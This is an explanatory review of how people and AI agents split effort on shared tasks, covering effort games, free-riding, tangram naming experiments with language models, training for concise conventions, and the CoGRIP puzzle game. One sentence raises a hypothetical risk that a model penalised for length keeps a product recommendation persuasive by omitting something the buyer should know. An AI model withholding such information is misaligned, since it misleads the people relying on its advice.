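# How people and artificial agents divide effort when they work toward a shared goal

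## What effort is in joint work, and when partners free-ride

Two partners working toward the same goal usually divide the effort without discussing it, as when two people clear a table or a person and a robot lift a crate. Psychologists, linguists, roboticists and economists have each studied part of this process, often under different names.

A person who holds a door spends a few seconds standing and pushing, which spares the person behind from opening it again. Santamaria and Rosenbaum (2011), in *Etiquette and Effort*, argue that the holder expects the follower to share the belief that they will spend less effort together than they would separately. They studied video of people passing through the door of a university building. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Reasons to Be Nice*, people held the door longer for two followers than for one, and followers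 hurried when they noticed someone holding it, as if to fulfil an "implicit pact".

Research on artificial agents also describes partners settling their effort without discussing it. In *Sharing the Cost of Success*, Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen (2024) start by observing that partners in a shared task want to succeed but also "implicitly negotiate the effort they put into the interaction". "Negotiate" is used loosely here, since each partner adjusts to what the other does without either making an offer.

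### What counts as effort

Effort is whatever a partner puts into the joint task, such as words, force, attention or time. Joint effort combines the effort of both partners. Sadler and colleagues, who built a puzzle game that penalizes both players for effort, average the two partners' efforts. Török and colleagues (2021) use the sum in *Computing Joint Action Costs* and conclude that people planning a movement together try to keep that sum low.

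It is hard to tell whether partners are saving effort or time. In *Rationality in Joint Action* (Török et al., 2019), pairs moved an object across a screen in two stages. The person who went first tended to choose the route that was shorter for the pair, even when this meant a longer stretch for one of them. But a shorter route also takes less time. *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action* (Azaad and Sebanz, 2025) separated effort from time by letting both partners drag objects at once, which doubled the dragging but not the time. Pairs favoured the nearer goal even when it took more dragging in total. They still favoured it when a single tap moved the objects any distance, as long as the objects' positions were easy to notice. So at least some of what looks like saving joint effort is probably a habit of saving time, or a rule of thumb about distance.

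Some of the effort in joint work goes into grounding, which means establishing that both partners understand an utterance well enough to go on. For example, a partner might ask "the blue one?", nod, or read an address back over the phone.

Effort cost is the weight a partner gives to a unit of its own effort. A minute of lifting has a higher effort cost for a tired person than for a rested one. A machine does not tire, so its designer chooses the weight, for instance as a penalty in the score the machine learns to maximise. In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Yu and Pant (2026) describe teams of software agents that share the benefit of a working system, while each agent's private cost is the computing it uses. They compare adjusting an agent's compute budget to giving a person a greater tolerance for hard work.

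### A game between a person and a machine

A small game shows how a division of labour can follow from these costs alone. A person supplies effort h and a machine supplies effort m, toward a target of 1. Each pays the squared shortfall plus its own effort cost times the square of its own effort. Writing a for the person's effort cost and b for the machine's:

- the person pays (1 − h − m)² + a·h²
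- the machine pays (1 − h − m)² + b·m²

Earlier research on movement also used cost functions of this form, which add error and effort. *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* (Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet, 2012) uses them to describe the roles two partners can take in a physical task, from rivals to teacher and student.

A best response is the action that costs a player least, given what the other does. To find the person's, hold m still and let h rise a little. The person's cost changes at the rate −2(1 − h − m) + 2a·h. The first part is the saving from a smaller shortfall and the second is the price of working harder. Cost is lowest where the two cancel, at a·h = 1 − h − m, and rearranging gives

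h = (1 − m)/(1 + a).

The same steps give the machine's best response, m = (1 − h)/(1 + b).

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Here it occurs where both formulas hold, at h = b/(a + b + ab) and m = a/(a + b + ab). When both effort costs are 1, each partner supplies a third of the target, and the remaining third goes unmet.

The person and the machine can reach equilibrium without discussing anything. Suppose the person first expects no help and supplies an effort of 1/2. The machine's best response is 1/4. The person then lowers their effort to 3/8, the machine raises its effort to 5/16, and after a few more rounds both are close to 1/3.

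The partners' equilibrium efforts are inversely proportional to their effort costs, so a machine with a tenth of the person's effort cost does ten times as much work as the person, and a machine with no effort cost does all the work. The table keeps the person's effort cost at 1 and compares the equilibrium efforts with those that would minimise the partners' combined cost.

| Machine's effort cost | Person's effort at equilibrium | Machine's effort at equilibrium | Person's effort, best for the pair | Machine's effort, best for the pair |
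|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Real people shift their effort in the direction this predicts, though perhaps not as far. Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, built a wrist robot based on a more elaborate version of the same game. When they set the robot to save more of the person's effort and less of its own, people pushed less and the robot pushed more, but participants still relied on the robot less than they could have.

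### Free-riding and sensible delegation

Free-riding means cutting one's own effort while sharing the result, so that the pair does worse than it could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* also ties free-riding to inefficiency. Because some people who would benefit from a good do not contribute, it is produced at a needlessly high cost or in too small an amount.

The top row of the table shows a mild case of free-riding. Each partner supplies 0.33 when 0.40 would be better for both, and the pair's combined cost is about 11 per cent higher than necessary. An extra unit of effort reduces the shortfall for both partners, but only one of them has to exert it. Yu and Pant trace to the economist Bengt Holmström the general result that self-interested team members all shirk when they share output equally and each bears the cost of working.

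In the other rows, the person does less, but their effort is closer to what a planner acting for the pair would choose. When the machine's cost falls to 0.1, the person's effort drops by three quarters, to almost exactly the planner's level. When the machine's cost is zero, the person does nothing, which is also what the planner would choose, so on these assumptions the person is delegating sensibly.

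Social loafing, a different measure, is the drop in effort when people work with others rather than alone. Experimenters have looked for it in people working with machines as well as with other people. In the game with equal costs, a person would supply 0.50 alone and 0.33 with a partner. Of this 0.17 drop, 0.10 is a reasonable response to having help and 0.07 is free-riding. Experimenters cannot tell from the drop alone how much of it is free-riding.

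Adding the machine's effort cost to the person's makes sense only if it reflects what the effort costs somebody, such as whoever pays for the computing. Suppose the true cost is 1 but the designer has set the weight to 0. The person, responding sensibly to the wrong weight, leaves all the work to the machine. The real cost is then 1, when an even split at 0.40 each would have reduced it to 0.4.

The larger worry is that effort may have benefits that the game leaves out. Suppose each unit of the person's effort also brings a benefit worth v, such as practice. When working with a free machine, a person who takes this benefit into account supplies v/(2a) instead of nothing, or 0.2 when a = 1 and v = 0.4. A person who overlooks the benefit, or whose practice would mainly benefit an employer, still supplies nothing. The target is met either way, so the loss is easy to miss.

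Skill is the obvious candidate. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models it with an equation for human capability H, which depends on the share of work D that people delegate:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, at rate α, and the small constant ε lets a complete beginner start learning. The second is forgetting, at rate β. If people delegate everything (D = 1), the learning term vanishes and skill decays. In a companion equation, delegation grows faster the further the AI's capability exceeds the person's, so losing skill leads to more delegation, which leads to further loss of skill. The form of the equations is assumed, and much of the conclusion follows from that assumption. Physical therapy provides stronger evidence. Jarrassé and colleagues report that in twenty years of robot-assisted rehabilitation, stroke survivors regained movement only when they actively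 tried to move, and not when they could rely on the robot to move the arm for them.

Effort also catches errors. In the model of *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a worker sets up a project, an AI attempts it, and the worker then reviews and corrects the output. The worker may misjudge how capable the AI is. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and a careful review would fix half of its mistakes. Review then prevents five failures in every hundred projects. A worker who believes the AI is right 99 per cent of the time expects review to prevent only one failure in two hundred, and may reasonably skip it. That worker makes less effort because they overestimate the AI, not because they are lazier than a better-informed colleague.

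### What changes when one partner moves first

So far both partners have adjusted their effort freely, but often one is committed before the other begins. If the first partner chooses knowing how the second will respond, the outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium.

If the machine goes first in the game with equal costs, and its designer knows that the person will make up half of whatever is missing, the machine minimizes its cost by supplying only 0.20. The person then supplies 0.40. The machine's cost falls from 0.22 to 0.20, and the person's rises from 0.22 to 0.32. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* proves a version of this for two people when a system's reliability depends on the sum of their efforts. Going first is always an advantage, and the system is never more reliable, and sometimes less, than if both had chosen at once.

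A designer can also commit a machine to a rule instead of an amount, such as matching whatever the person supplies. The person then chooses h to minimise (1 − 2h)² + h², which gives h = 0.40. The machine also supplies 0.40, so the effort is divided in the way that was best for the pair. Slacking off hurts the person more when the machine matches than when it always fills the gap. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) analyses a related choice in a chain of workers, where each one can react to the worker before. If the AI exerts effort no matter what, a manager does best to randomise which worker it replaces. If the manager can program the AI to react to the worker before it, the AI is best placed at the end of the chain.

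A matching machine has a drawback, of course: with a person who cannot contribute much, it will not contribute much either.

### Substitutes and complements

In the game, the partners' efforts are substitutes, meaning that one partner's effort can replace the other's. When the machine does more, the person has less to do, and the person's best response is to do less. Efforts are complements if each partner's effort makes the other's more useful, so that when one does more, the other has a reason to do more too.

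Varian uses the example of a city wall. If the defence depends on the total work put into the wall, the builders' efforts are substitutes. In his model, each unit of effort is equally burdensome to a builder, however much that builder has already done, and free-riding becomes extreme. The builder who gains most from the wall relative to the burden of a unit of effort does all the work, and the other does none. The one who does the work may not be the one who finds it easiest, since a slow worker who badly wants the wall may build it alone if the faster one is indifferent.

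If instead the defence depends on the lowest point of the wall, a builder gains nothing by building higher than the neighbour and puts the whole city at risk by building lower. Each builder does best to match the other, up to the height they think is worth the effort. Free-riding loses its appeal because the neighbour's work can't make up for a low stretch. David Hume made a similar observation about two neighbours draining a shared meadow, each of whom can see that the project is over if he fails to do his part.

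When efforts are complements, two builders who both expect a low wall will both build one, and neither can improve the outcome alone. This is closer to a coordination problem, which better information could solve, than to a conflict of interest. Moving first also has the opposite effect with complements. The first builder can raise a stretch of wall to the height that the less eager of the two would accept, confident that the other will match it. Varian shows that the pair then reaches the best of its possible equilibria.

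Laboratory games bear this out only in part. In *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, Potters and Suetens (2009) had pairs play a known, finite number of rounds and found significantly more cooperation under complements. In *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes*, Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2021) used games with no fixed end and found more cooperation under substitutes in the opening rounds. They attribute this to a cooperative first move being less risky under substitutes. They report that the lead did not last because players were more willing to follow a partner's cooperative move under complements. How much a pair cooperates at first may therefore be a poor guide to how much it cooperates later.

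Many real jobs combine contributions that complement each other with contributions that substitute for each other. *Collaborating with GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) describes a project in which two workers' contributions multiply, as when software needs both a working interface and a working back end. A free AI tool adds a little to the second worker's contribution, so the tool substitutes for that worker while the two workers complement each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first worker gives full effort, 1, with or without the tool. The second gives 0.25 without the tool and nothing with it, so adding the tool lowers the project's output from 4 to about 3.6.

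Taitler and Ben-Porat treat that fall as the harm. Their numbers allow a more forgiving reading, since the two workers' combined payoff, minus the cost of their effort, rises from about 1.0 to 1.5. But the second worker gets all of the gain, and the first ends up worse off. This is still free-riding, because the pair could reach about 2.5 if both used the tool and worked at full effort. Taitler and Ben-Porat also prove that an almost useless tool can take a worker from full effort to none, but they don't show how common such situations are.

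### Three timescales of adaptation

In mutual adaptation, each partner changes its behaviour in response to the other's over repeated interaction. Researchers use the term inconsistently. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, reviewed the field and found that authors use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. About 6 per cent of the papers they classified described adaptation in one direction only. It helps to ask when the partners adjust.

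Partners make some adjustments to their effort within a single interaction. A person who speeds up on seeing someone hold a door adapts in a second or two. In the wrist-robot experiments of Hafs and colleagues, the robot continually estimated how much weight the person gave to accuracy. For a typical participant, the estimate levelled off after about 20 seconds. Some of that delay may come from the estimating program, which starts from a preset guess, rather than from the person.

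Other changes appear only over repeated interactions. Over five assisted trials in the same study, the person's and the robot's forces became better coordinated, while accuracy, already good in the first trial, stayed the same. In *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, Van Zoelen watched people work with adaptive robots and software agents and saw them settle into one way of dividing a task, keep to it for a while, then switch abruptly when something in the task changed. Averaging over many pairs could easily make these jumps look like gradual improvement.

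The third timescale is the machine's training, which may end before the machine starts working with a particular person. Van Zoelen notes that most research on adaptive machines has them learn people's preferences beforehand from large amounts of data, and generally doesn't account for people continuing to learn too. Such a machine may still react to its partner from moment to moment, but the rule for how it reacts comes from its designers. In terms of the game, the designers have moved first, and the person working with the machine has to adapt.

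## People and language models naming the same pictures again and again

Effort is fairly easy to measure in conversation, because a transcript shows how many words each partner used and how often they took turns. Psychologists ask two people to refer repeatedly to the same pictures, which have no ordinary names. AI researchers now run the same kind of test with language models in place of one or both people.

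### The card-matching experiment

The classic version comes from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). Two students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram, a black figure made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, in two rows of six. The other, the matcher, had them in a random order. The director had to get the matcher to reproduce the target order quickly and accurately, and the two could talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then reordered both sets and the pair started again, for six trials in all. The eight pairs took about 25 minutes and misplaced only 2 per cent of the cards.

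Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 by the sixth, with the steepest drop between the first and second trials. Their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about 1.

One director began by saying that a figure looked like a person ice skating, "except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second trial he said "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that gave the matcher a chance to object. On the third he said much the same without the questioning tone. From the fourth trial on he called it "the ice skater", and on the sixth he said only that. Not every name settled so directly. Another figure started out as an angel flying away, became "the flying one" on the third trial, and ended up as "the angel".

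Matchers did part of this work. On the first trial, they accepted the director's opening description as it stood for 18 per cent of the figures. For many of the others, they asked for more detail, or suggested a detail and asked the director to confirm it. When one director called a figure the rabbit, the matcher answered with a drawn-out "uh", and the director added that it was asleep. By the sixth trial, matchers accepted 84 per cent of the opening descriptions as they stood. Psychologists call a temporary name that two partners settle on this way a conceptual pact, and many AI researchers call it a convention.

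Descriptions also got shorter within each trial, for the simpler reason that each card the matcher placed left fewer to confuse with the next one. This effect faded from 4.6 words per position filled on the first trial to 0.4 on the sixth. If length depended only on the number of cards left, the decrease would have been about the same on both trials, but by the sixth the pairs had names that worked however many cards remained.

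### Least collaborative effort

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that speakers and listeners minimise the work they do together, from the first attempt at a description until both accept it. Earlier theories held that a speaker picks the shortest phrase that will let the listener identify the object without help. Under Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's principle, a speaker can offer a phrase that may well be inadequate, as long as the partner can help fix it with little effort.

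This differs from each speaker saving their own effort. Suppose, leaving aside the matcher's final "okay", that a director can open in one of three ways.

| Director's opening | What happens next | Director's words | Matcher's words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full description of 20 words | The matcher understands at once | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A reasonable attempt of 6 words | Half the time, the matcher asks a 4-word question and gets a 6-word answer | 9 on average | 2 on average | 11 |
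| A vague hint of 2 words | The matcher spends 14 words guessing until the director says "yes" | 3 | 14 | 17 |

A director who had to succeed without help would give the full description. One who wanted only to save their own words would give the vague hint. That is free-riding, because the pair uses 17 words when 11 would be enough. If the pair minimises joint effort, the director makes the reasonable attempt.

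The transcripts look most like the middle row. Directors often began with a phrase they then had to extend, either because they were short of time or because they didn't know what the matcher would accept. The matchers' replies show the pattern more clearly. Matchers who did not understand often pinpointed the problem, for example by asking whether the figure was "kind of standing up". This took them more effort than saying "what?" every time, but it saved the director a longer search for what was wrong.

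This is good evidence that partners take each other's effort into account, but not that they minimise their exact combined effort, because nobody measured how hard it was to listen or to think of a description. The experimenters also timed the students and told them to be quick, so the pairs may partly have been saving time, as in the studies of shared movement.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that partners try to understand each other well enough for their current purpose, not perfectly. A listener who needs to find the speaker's house will check the address carefully, but may not check it when making small talk at a party.

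### Fatigue, practice or agreement

People who describe pictures for 25 minutes might shorten their descriptions just because they get tired of talking or better at the game, without any agreement between partners.

To test this, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, recruited 163 pairs and analysed the 151 who finished. Each pair played five blocks of a tangram game by text, swapping roles after every block. Five of the ten figures were targets in every block. The other five were controls, and each was a target only once, at different points in the game. If pairs shortened their descriptions just because they were tired, they should be as brief about a control figure that first comes up late in the game as about a figure they have already discussed four times.

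Descriptions shortened much more for the repeated figures than for the control figures, and accuracy and speed also improved more. In the researchers' statistical model, the number of words fell a little under a fifth as steeply for control figures as for repeated ones. Fatigue or general practice may therefore explain a small part of the shortening, but not most of it.

Two findings suggest that private practice, though it may help, does not fully explain why speakers get better at describing a particular figure. First, partners' descriptions of the same figure became more alike from block to block, even though a different person was now describing it. Second, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier work in which people shortened their descriptions less when they spoke into a tape recorder.

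Ji and colleagues also had partners separately describe 20 other figures before and after the game. Their descriptions of these undiscussed figures were slightly more alike afterwards, which suggests that the partners had come to see the figures more similarly and had not merely memorised labels. It is less clear whether repeatedly discussing a similar figure caused this change, because two statistical tests produced different results.

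### Models that kept talking

Vision-language models take in pictures as well as text. They learn from large amounts of human writing and can usually refer back to the whole conversation, so one might expect them to shorten their descriptions too. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested five models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. Each model described the same four similar photographs six times to GPT-4, which acted as the listener.

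With only the rules of the game to go on, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on. The two weaker models, IDEFICS and LLaVA, mostly repeated themselves. Hua and Artzi then tried increasingly direct prompts:

- When the prompt asked for enough information and no more, Claude and GPT-4 shortened their messages, but GPT-4 did so far less than people do.
- When the prompt asked for shorter messages on every trial, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude complied but kept switching to new words, so the listener had to work out each message afresh.
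- When the prompt also told them to reuse words from their earlier messages, and to stop changing a message once it could get no shorter, the same three models behaved much like people.

The last prompt describes the behaviour in so much detail that the prompt is of little use outside this game. The models did better as listeners. GPT-4's accuracy improved over the game at a rate close to people's, so it could follow a convention that it did not produce.

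A likely reason, given by Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, is that speaking and listening take effort for people, while a language model has no natural pressure to be brief. In terms of the effort game, training determines the weight on the model's words, and nobody had deliberately set that weight above zero. In 2025 two research groups tried to change the models' behaviour through training.

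### Learning from how people shorten

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, taught models to shorten references the way people do in ordinary conversation. They ran a program on 2,000 television scripts to find successive mentions of the same thing. From these mentions they built preference pairs, each with a stretch of dialogue, a continuation the model should prefer and one it should avoid.

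In one script, a character has already mentioned the Seattle Christmas parade. The preferred next line calls it "the parade", and the line to avoid repeats the full name. The training data included 11,106 pairs like this. Another 10,135 pairs taught the model to prefer the full description at first mention, because a listener who has never heard of the parade needs it.

The researchers also added a special marker to the text before every repeated mention, so that the model would first register that it was referring to something familiar and then choose its words. Training had two stages. The first taught the model where to put the marker while keeping its other behaviour close to the original. Its objective was to minimise

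−(average log-probability of the correct markers) + 20 × (average divergence from the original model on all other tokens),

where tokens are the words and word pieces that a model reads and writes. The second stage used the preference pairs. Write P(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation y, and P₀(y) for the original model's. The loss for each pair was

−σ(r(preferred)) + σ(r(avoided)), with r(y) = 0.1 × log(P(y)/P₀(y)),

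where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Minimising this loss pushes the preferred continuation up and the other one down. A more common method, direct preference optimisation, rewards only the gap between the two, so both can become less likely as long as the gap grows. The risk is greater when the two texts differ by a single phrase, as they do here.

Hua and colleagues trained two fairly small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on a game they had not trained on. The speaker had to describe one of four household words, such as "dustpan", without using the word itself, and GPT-4o-mini had to guess which it was. Over six repetitions, the trained Gemma shortened its messages by 26 per cent, from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and the trained Llama shortened its messages by 14 per cent. Both also settled on stable wording and became more accurate, while the untrained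 versions' messages often got longer. People still ended with much shorter messages, at 17.3 characters.

The second test was closer to ordinary use. The models completed 481 answers to questions about official documents, such as the rules for car dealers' signs, and GPT-4o judged which of two answers referred back to earlier topics more concisely. The trained Gemma beat its original version 121 times and lost 45 times, and most of the rest were ties. Scores on a general ability test changed little, rising 0.2 points for Gemma and falling 0.8 for Llama.

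Both parts of the training mattered. Models that only learned to copy the preferred lines repeated their first description word for word throughout the game. When Gemma had only preference training, its messages got longer during the game, although it did well on the document test.

The method includes no penalty for effort. The model learns how people shorten their messages, but Hua and colleagues acknowledge that it does not learn why they do so. They also did not test the trained models with human listeners, so the reduction in joint effort is inferred from shorter messages and a model's correct guesses.

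### Rewarding success and short messages together

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) penalized longer descriptions. They had one model describe pictures to another in simulated games, with four pictures and 20 turns per game. On each turn, the speaker model produced four candidate descriptions, and the listener model made a guess for each. The researchers then ranked the shortest description that had worked above every candidate that was longer or had failed.

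Suppose the four candidates are 12, 9, 6 and 3 words long, and the listener guesses correctly from all except the 3-word one. The 6-word description then wins against the other three, because the shortest successful description wins. Training on these pairs made the speaker favour the winners. The training method, identity preference optimisation, widens the gap between winner and loser towards a fixed target. The data came from 500 simulated games with photographs and 400 with tangrams, and the main speaker model was Gemma-3-12B.

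The method compares only candidate descriptions for the same turn, so it doesn't directly reward a description for being shorter than the previous one. Descriptions presumably get shorter over a game because a longer shared history allows shorter ones to succeed. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give roughly the same explanation for the shortening in people.

Vaduguru and colleagues tested the result with human listeners, who played 126 games with photographs and 120 with tangrams. Each listener played one game with the new model and one with a comparison model, in random order. In the photograph games, the new model's messages shortened by 41 per cent over the game while success rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, messages shortened by 29 per cent and success rose by 27 per cent. On the last repetition, listeners responded faster to the new model than to the comparison models, so its shorter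 messages seem to have saved them effort rather than shifted work onto them. But in the photograph games, listeners reported no clear preference for the new model.

Training speakers on each part of the reward separately showed that both were needed. A speaker rewarded only for success was more accurate with people, but its messages were much longer and grew by a further 7 per cent over the game. It had learned to reuse words that worked, but was not rewarded for dropping any. A speaker rewarded only for keeping messages short wrote nearly useless ones. The researchers tested this version only with model listeners, and accuracy in the photograph games fell nearly to chance.

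The penalty applies only to the speaker's words, whereas the puzzle game of Sadler and colleagues penalises both players. This makes little difference in a guessing game, because a shorter message also gives the listener less to read. It could matter more when a short message leaves the listener with a lot to work out. Vaduguru and colleagues raise a more serious case, in which a model keeps a product recommendation short and persuasive by leaving out something the buyer should know.

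Both groups also found that many people, unlike the students of 1986, did not settle on names for the pictures. Hua and colleagues excluded 35.5 per cent of their human speakers from the comparison because they kept changing their descriptions, and attributed this to misread instructions. Vaduguru and colleagues found the same pattern in 9 of 30 human speakers with photographs and 6 of 12 with tangrams, and say the reasons are unknown. The usual human benchmark therefore describes people who settle on names, perhaps two thirds of those who take part online.

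### Newer general-purpose models

Experiments published in 2026 show that general-purpose models can now form short, stable names, but mostly when told to. Jones and colleagues had people and GPT-5 describe ten tangrams to each other over five blocks, swapping roles after every turn. The participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a model.

| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description |
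|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | fell from 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | fell from 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 in the last block |

The two copies of GPT-5 were more accurate than the human pairs but barely shortened their descriptions. If using more words takes a model almost no effort, a long description that always works may be a sensible choice for two models. But a person reading four words a second needs 14 seconds to read 56 words and a second and a half to read 6.

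Other studies had less favourable results. *TRACE*, a 2026 paper on tangram descriptions, cites a 2025 experiment by Zhao and Conwell in which five leading models, working in pairs, formed no conventions comparable to people's. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs matched photographs of baskets over four rounds. Two copies of GPT-5.2 began by using about three times as many words as two people, did not use fewer in later rounds, and fell in accuracy from 92 to 77 per cent.

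A follow-up, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), explains much of the disagreement. The researchers repeated the basket game with pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these experiments. Unlike the previous study, they kept the pictures from earlier rounds in view, and accuracy was high throughout. The earlier decline may have been due more to the missing pictures than to an inability to cooperate.

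The models were still long-winded when prompted to be informative but concise, with GPT-5.5 pairs using about 710 words per round and GPT-5.2 pairs about 1,250. A prompt that bluntly demanded shorter descriptions cut these totals by 76 and 63 per cent respectively. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 went from about five words per basket in the first round to fewer than three in the fifth, with 97.5 per cent accuracy. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as answer format, so the demand for brevity may not explain all of the reduction.

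Speakers can also start using short names too early. Five words may be enough for another copy of the same model but too few for a person who sees the picture differently. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether partners had agreed on their words by comparing descriptions of the same tangram from two different pairs, at similar points in their games. People's wording overlapped less across pairs than between real partners, as expected if each pair has its own names. With GPT-5, the overlap was just as high across pairs as between partners, because the models tend to describe a figure in the same way whoever the partner is.

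The models may still have learned something from playing together. Jones and colleagues take the rise from 56 to 99 per cent as a sign that something developed during the game. A matcher could learn which figure goes with a description even if the director would have given any partner the same description.

Pairs of a person and a model had the most trouble in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. People mostly described the figures by what they looked like, such as a skater, while GPT-5 mostly listed shapes and positions. The researchers then prompted GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. With this prompt, pairs of a person and GPT-5 used about as few words as human pairs, but they still made more mistakes and had fewer words in common. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt were brief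 and accurate. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the pictures in similar enough ways before they can agree on names for them.

The models in these pairs wrote far more than they needed to, so they were not free-riding, but much of the burden fell on people. In the first basket study, pairs in which a person directed and GPT-5.2 matched used more words than any other kind of pair. The model often repeated a whole description back, where a human matcher would say "got it". Confirmation can be worth the effort, as when a robot checks an instruction before acting, but GPT-5.2 confirmed things whether or not there was any doubt.

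When the model directed, some people began by asking questions and then gave up because the answers didn't help. Asking is less worthwhile when the answers are less useful, so it was reasonable to stop. The training with success and cost has not yet been tested with people who can ask questions. In the games that Vaduguru and colleagues ran with people, the model always described the pictures, and the person could reply only by clicking on one.

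## A puzzle game that charges both players for effort

Sadler and colleagues built CoGRIP, a puzzle game that penalises both partners for effort, to find out whether artificial players can learn to share the work of reaching a goal. They published it a year before Vaduguru and colleagues penalised a speaker model for long descriptions. The players are small neural networks that learn only this game, from scratch, so the experiments show an early method and don't measure what current language models can do.

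### One player talks and the other moves

The board is a grid of tiles with coloured puzzle pieces on it, each made of five squares. The smallest board is 12 tiles by 12 and holds four pieces, one of which is the target. The guide knows which piece is the target but can only speak. The follower can't ask questions, and its only options are to move a gripper one tile, wait, or take the piece under the gripper. At every time step the guide says something or stays silent, and then the follower acts. The episode ends when the follower takes any piece, or after 30 steps on the smallest board.

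The follower sees colours and shapes only in a window of 7 by 7 tiles around the gripper. Further away, it sees where the pieces are but not what they look like. "Take the green W" is therefore little help until that piece is in the window, and the guide may do better to mention its location first, such as the top right corner.

A guide can give the follower a direction at every step, or it can describe the target once and then say nothing. Sadler and colleagues expected the best strategy to lie in between, with a description at the start, silence while things go well, and a confirmation at the end. They took the idea from the card-matching experiment of 1986, in which directors needed fewer turns as the partners got used to each other.

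### What each action costs

| Player | Action | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | Silence | 0 |
| Guide | Confirming ("yes, this way") or declining ("not this piece") | 1 |
| Guide | A direction ("go left", "take") | 2 |
| Guide | A description ("take the green W") | 3 |
| Follower | Waiting | 0 |
| Follower | Moving one tile | 2 |
| Follower | Taking a piece | 3 |

These weights are assumptions. For the guide, Sadler and colleagues sorted what human guides said in an earlier puzzle experiment and ranked it by how much thinking each kind of statement seemed to need. A description has the highest weight because the guide has to compare the target with all the other pieces. For the follower, they ranked the actions by physical energy, reasoning that lifting is harder than sliding.

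The score converts the number of steps and each player's total effort to a common scale with S(x) = 1 − 0.9·x/30, where 30 is the step limit. It then combines them:

score = ½·S(steps) + ¼·S(guide's effort) + ¼·S(follower's effort) + outcome

The outcome is +1 for the right piece and −1 for a wrong piece or none. Multiplying this out for the small board gives a simpler form:

score = 1 − 0.015·steps − 0.0075·(guide's effort + follower's effort) + outcome

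A time step lowers the score as much as two units of effort, and a failure lowers it as much as 267 units. Every failure scores below zero. Even the success that takes the most effort the rules allow, with 30 steps and a description at each, scores about 0.42.

Suppose the target lies two tiles up and one to the right. The follower moves up twice, moves right once and takes the piece. These four steps take the follower 9 units of effort, whatever the guide does.

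| What the guide does | Guide's effort | Follower's effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a direction at every step | 8 | 9 | 1.8125 |
| Describes the piece, stays silent twice, then confirms | 4 | 9 | 1.8425 |
| Describes the piece, then stays silent | 3 | 9 | 1.8500 |

Replacing the constant directions with a description and a confirmation halves the guide's effort but raises the score by only 0.03. A wrong piece lowers the score by 2 points, so the gain disappears if the quieter guide makes the follower fail just 1.5 percentage points more often, which is about four of the 245 test boards. Hesitation can also cancel the gain, since two steps of waiting lower the score by 0.03, and one move in the wrong direction, plus the move back, lowers it by 0.06. Describing saves more effort on longer routes, where a steering guide has more directions to give, but a learner that tries both strategies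 will see little difference at first.

A guide that describes the piece and then says nothing also scores slightly higher than the in-between strategy that Sadler and colleagues had in mind, provided the follower manages without the confirmation. Confirming is worth the effort only if it prevents a mistake or a delay.

### Scripted partners and learning partners

Two networks trained together from scratch might develop a private code in which "left" means right. They would score well together but be useless to a person. To prevent this, Sadler and colleagues wrote a scripted guide and a scripted follower that use words in the ordinary way, and first trained each network with a scripted partner.

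The scripted guide first describes the target piece, choosing its words with the Incremental Algorithm. This standard procedure goes through an object's properties in a fixed order and keeps each one that rules out at least one of the other pieces. If the target is a green W, and the others are a green T, a red W and a blue X, "green" rules out the red W and the blue X, and "W" rules out the green T, so the guide says "take the green W". It then speaks only when the gripper is over a piece or when the follower has moved or waited beyond a set threshold. It confirms the move if the gripper has come closer to the target, and rejects the move or gives a direction if the gripper has moved away. According to Sadler and colleagues, guides of this kind had already worked with human followers.

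The scripted follower keeps a plan of up to six actions and carries them out one by one. Its confidence drops slightly with each step that gets no feedback, so it occasionally waits. A confirmation restores its confidence, a "no" clears the plan, and a direction or a new description replaces the plan.

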